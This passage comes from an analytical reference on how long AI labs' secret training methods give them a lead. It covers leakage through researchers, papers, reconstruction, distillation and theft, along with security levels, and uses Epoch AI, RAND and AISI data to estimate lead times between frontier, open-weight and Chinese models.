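Nesov drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 with a detailed report on how it trained the model. Meta used a conservative design without mixture-of-experts and about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, or two and a half months on 16,000 H100s. By Nesov's account, the leading labs were using about as much compute, and Meta's model was close to theirs in capability. He argued that if OpenAI or Google had secrets worth 10x the compute, their models should have been far better than Meta's. He concluded that the leading labs had no very effective secrets, and that nobody else did either, since the leading labs would already have borrowed them.

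Nesov was arguing against someone who believed that published improvements to the Transformer since 2017 added up to 1,000x. He estimated 5x to 20x, and assumed that Llama already included about 5x. If the total were really 1,000x, another 200x would remain, enough to match Llama with 128 H100s in six weeks for about $300,000, but no such model existed. His opponent conceded that the 1,000x might be wrong, and agreed that the leading labs didn't seem to have more than a 2x advantage over published methods.

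The weak point is the assumption of equal compute, because closed labs don't publish how much they use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. A lab that used a secret 3x efficiency gain to cut costs would have a large advantage even though its model looked unremarkable. Nesov's answer was that the leading labs had more compute available than Meta used, and would have trained a much better model if their methods had allowed it.

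Anthropic's costs suggest that its methods had some edge over Meta's. Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, by Josephson's figures, and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on the similar H800 chip. DeepSeek's stated cost of about $6 million implies a price of $2.15 an hour, at which Llama would have cost about $66 million. If "a few tens" means $20–40 million, Llama cost 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably the better model. This is a rough calculation from a company's own statement, but the ratio is about the same as the gain from one hardware generation.

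DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that Llama did not use the best available methods. It came out five months after Llama, used about 11 times less chip time, and scored 94.1 against Llama's 86 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite benchmark. So methods well over 2x more efficient than Meta's were available. However, DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei argued that V3 was no more than "on trend". He expected costs to fall about 4x in a year and judged V3 about 2x worse than the American models on the scaling curve, so he considered a cost 8x lower than theirs normal.

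### Evidence since the two arguments

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 allows a rough check of what a leading lab's private methods could do with far more compute. By Nesov's estimate, GPT-4.5 took about 75 times as much compute as Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1. The equation of Mertens and colleagues predicts that 75 times the compute would add about 1.5 to the log-odds of a score, but GPT-4.5 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 0.7 on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI seems to have got less from its compute than DeepSeek did with published methods. MMLU-Pro may be a poor test for such a large model, because scores near the top leave little room to improve, but the result doesn't suggest that OpenAI's private methods gave it a tenfold advantage.

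Reasoning models are the closest match to Aschenbrenner's forecast. The early gain of roughly 10x on some benchmarks did come from reinforcement learning, as he had expected, but the lasting divergence between labs that he predicted didn't happen here, because others followed OpenAI within months. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI's advantage was knowing that the approach worked, and it doesn't appear to have used it more efficiently than its imitators.

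Meta reported another 10x gap in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark. It said that it had rebuilt its pre-training methods over nine months and could now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reported that the changes covered architecture, optimisation and data. Meta measured the saving by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law, so the figure depends on small-scale results holding at full size.

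If Meta's claim is right, one of the richest AI companies had been training with methods about ten times less efficient than what was possible a year later. Part of that gap is ordinary progress, since the usual estimates are that the whole field improves 3x to 10x a year. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reports that the new methods are also substantially more efficient than the top base models on the market. Even so, Muse Spark only caught up with the frontier. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that it did so in a single release but still trailed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a benchmark of professional tasks. A major lab can evidently fall far behind in methods, then recover within a year if it can afford the researchers and compute.

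Aschenbrenner's "couple of years" had passed by the middle of 2026, so his forecast can be checked, and open-weight models give the broadest evidence. According to Epoch AI, they have been about four months behind closed models on the ECI since January 2026. At 10.7x a year, the fastest growth rate in the lead-time tables, four months of growth is about 2.2x in effective compute. Most labs that release open models have less compute than the leaders, which could by itself account for a gap of that size.

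Aschenbrenner could reply that his forecast was conditional on the labs protecting their secrets, which they never did. Distillation and benchmark tuning also help the open models, so the leaders' methods may be better than a 2.2x gap implies. If distillation makes up for a factor of three and compute differences explain none of the gap, the leaders' private advantage would be closer to 7x. If the open labs have a third of the leaders' compute and distillation gives them nothing, their methods would have to be slightly better than the leaders'.

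## How long secret methods stay secret

A lab's edge in methods lasts until its rivals use the same methods or find others that work as well. In the two best-documented cases, rivals matched or came close to a new result within four to seven months of seeing it. The methods were secret for longer than that, because secrecy starts when a lab first uses a method, but only the labs know how much longer. These cases may also understate how long secrets last, because outsiders can't time a secret that never came out.

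### People who move and talk

Much of what leaks from a lab is knowledge its researchers carry with them. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Latent Space hosts Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli explain how unpublished ideas spread. Wang's short answer was San Francisco parties, where people who studied or worked together talk. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can move straight to a competitor. They may not take code or documents, but they can use what they have learned. Wang thinks any valuable idea gets out eventually because the community is so small, although it may reappear under a different name.

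A researcher who changes labs brings the idea and a sense of which experiments worked, but not the colleagues and systems that made it useful. Fanelli compared two groups of founders. Mistral's came from Meta, where some had worked on the first LLaMA model, and they soon built a better model for its size. Anthropic's came from OpenAI, but in early 2024 Fanelli put their Claude models at the level of GPT-3.5, a generation behind GPT-4. He thought the outcome depended on which part of the work each person had done at their previous lab. Anthropic had caught up by mid-2024.

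Researchers also tend to move to the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A rich leading lab therefore gains ideas from poorer rivals while losing some of its own. If two frontier labs pay equally well, the one with more secrets stands to lose more when researchers move between them.

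Some leaks are unintentional. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and the experts ranked human contact as the most serious threat. Former employees may not realise that something they know is secret. A stranger at a conference can draw out details with friendly technical questions, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly.

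### Papers

Rivals learn much more from a paper than from a conversation, including the method and the experiments behind it, but the lab chooses what to publish and when. According to Wang, in early 2024 OpenAI had given some detail about its image systems but little about its language models, Google DeepMind was publishing many papers without releasing the models, and Anthropic was publishing research on what happens inside models but nothing about how it trained Claude.

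Open labs depend heavily on published work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists the pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, and even that probably overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

Epoch AI points out that the big labs still follow the academic literature and can copy any method that an open lab describes. A leader that keeps its own methods secret can therefore use a rival's published discoveries almost immediately.

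### Working backwards from a released model

Some methods are visible from outside, a property Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. Outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, its answers and how quickly it responds, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. If the lab releases the model's weights, rivals can learn more about how it works.

The best example of reconstruction is RoseTTAFold, which a small academic team built within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. The academics knew AlphaFold 2's broad design, including its use of attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training techniques. DeepMind published those on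 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold also took less compute, about 1.4×10²¹ FLOP, or roughly half of AlphaFold 2's. The Epoch writer still guesses that AlphaFold 2 used its compute more efficiently, because it was so much more accurate. The academics had reproduced most of the result, and the remaining ten-point gap in accuracy probably came partly from the details DeepMind had kept private.

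### Knowing that it can be done

Sometimes the most useful thing a rival learns is that an approach works, because it can then spend its whole research budget on that approach instead of on several ideas that may fail. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

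The actual copying may have been much faster. A writer at Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and finds this believable. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, so if the story is true, outsiders saw a five-month gap between the two companies' products even though the method had been copied within about two weeks.

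OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its method was already secret before the announcement. A leading lab can extend this early period of secrecy by delaying a release, but it gives up revenue in the meantime. Once customers are using a product, the lab can't hide what the product does.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, lets a rival train its model to imitate the leader's without learning how the leader made it. When the leader releases a better model, the rival has to collect new answers from that one.

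Rivals can start distilling a new model quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting exchanges, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

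The reported total has since grown to over 44.8 million exchanges, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from SCSP, an American technology-policy group. The increase came after Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million between April and June. These are Anthropic's allegations, and no outsider has verified the counts. SCSP also cautions that benchmark scores can't show how much of Chinese labs' gains came from distillation and how much from their own engineering.

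How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Epoch AI looked at versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Matching their scores without distillation would take several times more pre-training compute for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and at least hundreds of times more for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI's writer distrusts the MATH figure because the two estimates differ so much.

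Broader evidence suggests a smaller saving:

- The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution.
- OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

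The writer concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute a lab needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. That could cancel a one-generation advantage of 2.5x, at least until the lab matches the model it is copying. Distillation also takes little data. DeepSeek's distilled models needed about 4 billion output tokens, and MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion from Claude.

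However, a small model can store only part of a large model's knowledge. On GPQA, R1 scored 71.5%, while its distilled versions scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work, and OpenAI's mini models are often weak at recalling facts. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning on practice tasks, so a rival still has to build those tasks and the systems that run them.

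The leading labs are also making distillation harder. The most valuable material is the model's reasoning, which contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes a campaign that had been extracting this reasoning since early July. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that new safeguards cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

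IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's early estimate that its safeguards cut the data distillers collected by 90–99%. It also reports anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI, whose defences seemed weaker. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but one would expect it, because a rival can distil whichever strong model is easiest to reach. The leader's defences therefore protect only its lead over that model.

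### Theft

A thief can get the complete written recipe, including code, settings and internal analysis. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes for obtaining a lab's methods. Most could also be used to steal model weights, but six are specific to methods, including looking over a researcher's shoulder and recording a meeting. A few sentences picked up by a hidden microphone may be enough to convey a valuable idea, but an attacker would struggle to extract a huge weights file that way. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit careless former employees or exposed passwords.

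Someone who steals a recipe can't use it without the compute, data and engineers to run it, though they could sell it to someone who has them. Schneider asked his guests whether a government that stole GPT-4's weights and read OpenAI's email for a few months would have everything it needed. Wang thought it would lack the practical skill to run huge clusters, some of which was specific to the datacenters Microsoft had built for OpenAI. Fanelli compared this to the Soviet semiconductor industry, which could copy a chip but not the process for making the next one, so it soon fell behind again.

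These obstacles protect a lab from a foreign government with little experience of training large models, but much less from another frontier lab, which already has the clusters and the engineers. A competitor of equal size could probably use a stolen 2.5x method in its next training run.

### What copying costs

AI labs use most of their research and training compute for experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which follow the leading labs, spend much more on experiments than on their final runs. If copying removed the need to experiment, these companies should spend far less on experiments.

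DeepSeek-V3's training cost of under $6 million covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite outside estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

Still, testing an individual idea can take little compute. Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the compute of every model trained for the paper that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do that much computing in about a day and a half. Training GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much compute as those experiments.

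About half of the 36 innovations needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing speed than eight H100s provide. Nine needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, but they could still require a large cluster for a short time. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training across many chips, on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

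Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at large scale. Without the failures, the figures are a poor guide to the resources needed to discover a method, but a better guide to those needed to copy it, since a rival that knows what worked can skip the failures. The rival still has to check that the method works at its own scale and with the other methods it uses.

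Barnett found that the compute used in experiments to develop published pre-training methods grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x), excluding methods that needed a negligible amount. If the trend continues, the median method in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and a cluster of about 1,000 H100s. A frontier lab could easily supply this, so compute alone won't stop one frontier lab from copying another. The leading labs' private methods may take more compute to develop, however.

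### Secrets that lasted more than a year

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares AI labs to quantitative trading firms. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. The comparison has limits, because trading firms don't sell their strategies, while AI labs sell access to their models, and competitors can buy it.

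GPT-4 is the closest thing to an example in AI. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022. When Wang spoke to Schneider about a year and a half later, OpenAI had still not disclosed the model's size, and Wang said no open model came close to GPT-4. But outsiders had some idea of its design, because the programmer George Hotz had said on Wang's podcast that it was a mixture-of-experts model.

This shows that a lab can keep parts of a recipe private for well over a year, but not that a secret method kept rivals behind for that long. Few companies could afford a training run of GPT-4's size, and researchers had already published the mixture-of-experts idea.

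Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others could remain valuable for years. The advantage lasts until another lab discovers the same method or something better replaces it. It would last longest if outsiders can't see the method, few people need to understand it, and no one else is likely to think of it. Many of the most important ideas lack these properties. The experts in the RAND study noted that someone could describe the Transformer's main idea in a casual conversation.

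### From secrecy to lead time

A leader that keeps making discoveries always holds some secrets, even if each one leaks eventually. Suppose that rivals start using every idea S years after the leader does, and that the leader's methods improve by a factor of a each year. At any moment, the rival has the methods that the leader had S years ago, so the leader's multiplier is

M = a^S

Substituting this into the lead-time formula, T = ln M / ln g, gives

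T = S × ln a / ln g

where g is still the yearly growth in the rival's effective compute. This formula and the figures below are this reference's own arithmetic.

If methods improve 3x and effective compute grows 10.7x a year, each month of secrecy gives about two weeks of lead. After six months of secrecy, the leader's methods are 1.7x as efficient as its rival's, which gives a lead of 2.8 months. To keep a one-generation advantage of 2.5x, the leader needs ten months of secrecy, which gives a lead of 4.6 months. A two-year lead needs 4.3 years of secrecy, by which time the leader's methods would be about 115x as efficient as its rival's.

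| Software gain per year (a) | Growth in training compute | Lead from six months of secrecy | Secrecy needed for a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 3.55x | 1.6 months | 7.6 years |
| 3x | 3.55x | 2.8 months | 4.3 years |
| 10x | 3.55x | 3.9 months | 3.1 years |
| 3x | 1.4x | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 3x | none | 6 months | 2 years |

*The rival's effective compute grows by the product of the first two columns.*

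The lead is shorter than the secrecy period whenever training compute is growing, because the rival can use its extra chips to reach the leader's old level before it learns the leader's old methods. Faster software progress makes secrecy more valuable, because the leader discovers more in each month its methods stay private.

The time a rival needs to get a leaked method working counts as part of the period of secrecy. If turning a rumour into a working training run takes three months, that adds 1.4 months to the lead. The four months between o1 and R1 would add 1.9 months, and the two weeks Anthropic reportedly needed would add less than a month.

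The formula assumes that the rival discovers nothing itself. If the rival independently finds methods that provide half of the leader's secret gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, the lead halves. Six months of secrecy would then give a lead of only six weeks.

### What better secrecy would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger kind of attacker.

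| Level | Attacker | Attacker's resources for one operation | How the lab separates its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | No separation, only standard security |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments with access lists and monitored transfers |
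| ISL4 | Leading state hacking groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

*Condensed from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The budgets are upper limits, and an insider at ISL3 has fewer resources but much better access.*

The main tool is compartmentalization, or dividing a lab's secrets so that no single person or account can reach them all. The RAND study illustrates every security level with the same hypothetical request. A researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With no separation, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the researcher's manager asks the team responsible for the recipe,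 and that team's leader sends a summary.

At ISL3, someone with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out its techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and the lab marks the recipient's copy so that it can trace a leak. At ISL5, the recipient doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings on removable media.

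Each higher security level protects secret methods better but slows the research that depends on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at the first two levels, noticeable limits at ISL3, and changes to how a lab operates at ISL4 and ISL5. Those changes could include restrictions on travel, remote work and social media, and even living on site. ISL5 also bars people from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is awkward in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and had significant drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them.

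The RAND study doesn't quantify the slowdown. Aschenbrenner uses 10% as an illustration and argues that the United States would gain by accepting it. He thinks the secrets can be protected because only dozens of people need the details of any given breakthrough, and the labs could vet and monitor them closely. Thousands have access to the most important secrets.

The formula supports his view when the rival mainly copies. If security slowed the leader's software progress by 10% but doubled the secrecy period from six months to twelve, the lead would rise from 2.8 months to 5.3. Ten extra days of secrecy would be enough to make up for the slowdown.

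The same 10% would shorten the lead by about half a month every year against a rival that makes its own discoveries at the old speed. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons, because a lab that tightens security alone loses ground to its American competitors even if the country as a whole benefits. He concludes that the strongest measures will need government help.

Security also can't stop a rival from having the same idea, or from seeing in a released model that an approach works. The strictest security levels take years to reach, because a lab must first construct shielded buildings and vet its staff. If today's secrets last only months, a lab that starts now would mostly be protecting future discoveries.

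## How far ahead labs have been in practice

Since 2024, the leading labs have usually matched each other's best released models within weeks or a few months, and the best open-weight and Chinese models have trailed by roughly four to eight months. The lead-time formula gives similar lags for compute advantages of 1.2x to 5x. The observed lags are based only on released models, so they may understate the leaders' advantage.

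### Time at the top of the index

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since then. As of June 2026, the median leading model had stayed on top for about seven weeks.

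A lab can lead for much longer than any one of its models, because labs overtake their own models. In Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, seven publicly released models held first place between August 2025 and mid-June 2026, and six of them came from OpenAI. The other, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, interrupted OpenAI's lead for 23 days.

The scores are too imprecise to prove that OpenAI led for so long. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and both models have an uncertainty range of about 158 to 170. Small revisions can also change which model leads. In Epoch AI's scores from the month before, Gemini 3.1 Pro had led for two weeks in February and March.

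Leads have become shorter partly because the index is rising faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 3-point lead would last six months at the slower rate and under three months at the faster one.

### How quickly the top labs match each other

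The table shows how long another lab took to match each model that led the index between August 2025 and June 2026.

| Leading model | Released | Score | First model from another lab to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 6 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | GPT-5.2, 11 December | 3 weeks |
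| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April | 10 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | None by mid-June, but Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points on 9 June | Over 7 weeks |

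*Lags calculated from Epoch AI's June 2026 scores for publicly released models.*

The lead-time formula, T = ln M / ln g, can be solved for the compute multiple instead:

M = gᵀ

If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, the six completed lags in the table correspond to effective compute advantages of about 1.2x to 2x. A 2.5x edge would have lasted 4.6 months, longer than any of those lags. Either no lab had an edge that large over all of its main competitors, or competitors made up for it with more compute or different methods.

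The index scores support a similar conclusion. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a 2.5x multiplier adds as much as the frontier gains in a little over three months, or about 4 points on the index at 14 points a year. At release, Gemini 3 Pro was 3 points ahead of the best model from any other lab, GPT-5.2 Pro was 1.3 points ahead and GPT-5.4 Pro was 2.4 points ahead. Only GPT-5.5 Pro, at 5 points ahead, led by more than a generation's worth, and Anthropic nearly closed that gap in seven weeks.

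Some labs with plenty of compute fall much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6×10²⁵, though it labels both figures speculative. In April 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, below what GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. An eight-month lag corresponds to about a 5x gap in effective compute, so if xAI's later runs were as large as its rivals', weaker methods set it back roughly two hardware generations. Meta's Muse Spark did better, scoring 154.6 the same month, about level with the four-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

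### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

To get the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took each day's best open model and looked for the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than it. It tested this by repeatedly resampling its benchmark results and recalculating the scores. If the open model beat an earlier leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up with that model.

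That rule favours the open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, because the frontier takes almost seven months to rise 8 points at its current pace.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models with that of closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones needing expert knowledge. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

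Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One required 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber tasks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

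In AISI's tests, open models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap in hacking ability seemed to be narrowing while the general gap measured by Epoch AI widened slightly. More recent measurements are at the longer end of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

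The measured gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

| Measure of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Comparable closed model | Lag |
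|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index, actual scores | Slightly below Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

*The last lag is calculated from Epoch AI's June 2026 scores.*

How long rivals took to catch up has also depended on what they had to copy. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compared models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first open model to match GPT-4 was Llama 3 405B, more than a year later. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's reasoning model, but didn't fully match it on WeirdML. Matching GPT-4 took a very large training run, which few open developers could afford in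 2023, while R1 mainly required a new training technique.

### The gap between the United States and China

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models also includes closed ones. Epoch found that American labs had developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

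In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri argues against loosening AI regulation to win a race with China, partly because leads do not last. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that advantages disappear within months.

A gap in percentage points on a benchmark can shrink even if the time lag doesn't, because scores have a ceiling. Abiri is right that rivals reach any given level within months, but the leader has usually advanced further by then. A country that stays seven months ahead has a lasting lead, though seven months may not be enough to be decisive.

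### What the lags imply about compute

The table converts the observed lags into compute multiples using M = gᵀ. Each column assumes 3.55x annual growth in training compute and a different rate of software progress.

| Observed lag | Software 1.57x a year (g = 5.6) | Software 3x a year (g = 10.7) | Software 10x a year (g = 35.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median model's time on top) | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.6x |
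| 4 months (open models, 2026) | 1.8x | 2.2x | 3.3x |
| 7 months (average US–China gap) | 2.7x | 4.0x | 8.0x |
| 12 months (GPT-4) | 5.6x | 10.7x | 35.5x |

At the middle rate, the open models' four-month lag corresponds to a 2.2x gap in effective compute, close to one hardware generation. A seven-month lag is closer to two generations. Uncertainty about software progress makes little difference to the estimates for these short lags, but the estimate for GPT-4's lead ranges from under 6x to over 35x.

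These multiples reflect every difference between the labs, including compute, methods and data, so they don't isolate the effect of any lab's secrets. Much of GPT-4's multiple, for example, may have come from hardware.

### Why labs with less compute are not a year behind

Labs that develop open models tend to have much less compute than the leaders. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be almost 12 months behind if it knew the same methods and its compute grew at the same rate. Zhipu AI has less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute, but its GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic by only about three to seven months.

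In its essay on labs with little compute, Epoch AI considers three ways they could make up the difference: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps labs with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

Invention is the least convincing explanation for how labs with fewer chips keep up. Such a lab does have a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and it risks less by trying them because its training runs are smaller. DeepSeek invented several methods that other labs adopted, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering. But richer labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers, and many of the most important advances, including the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

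Leaders and followers can copy each other, so according to the essay, copying probably could not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. But distillation helps the follower much more. If it reduced a tenfold gap to fourfold, the formula would give a lag of seven months, which is also the average gap between American and Chinese models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a rough check of how quickly the compute a follower needs falls. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 149.7 on the index, almost the same as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. So the compute needed for that score fell about 15x a year, close to the median rate of 16x that Aaron Scher found for models catching up with older results.

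That rate implies a lag of less than a year. DeepSeek's training compute roughly doubled each year between R1 and V4 Pro. If a follower's compute doubles and its methods improve 16x every year, its effective compute grows 32x a year, and it makes up a tenfold deficit in eight months. This assumes the leader's lead doesn't grow in the meantime. The rate also includes gains from distillation, so it would fall if the leaders stopped their rivals from copying outputs.

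Measurement may explain part of the difference. The tenfold figure compares total spending on compute, including experiments and serving customers, so the gap between individual training runs can be smaller. A follower can also put more of its effort into the benchmarks in an index.

An Epoch AI writer thinks Chinese labs are unlikely to narrow the gap with American labs much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls limit the chips Chinese labs can buy. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Over a longer period, Chinese labs could get more chips by renting them abroad, smuggling them or buying better domestic ones.

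Followers may not be aiming for the top score. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI calculated from the developers' advertised prices that DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50. A lab that competes on price can do well with a model that is several months behind.

### OpenAI and the memory prediction

In the Ironwood argument, Nesov predicted that OpenAI would have too little memory to serve very large models to all its users until mid to late 2026, and would then fall about two years behind Google and Anthropic.

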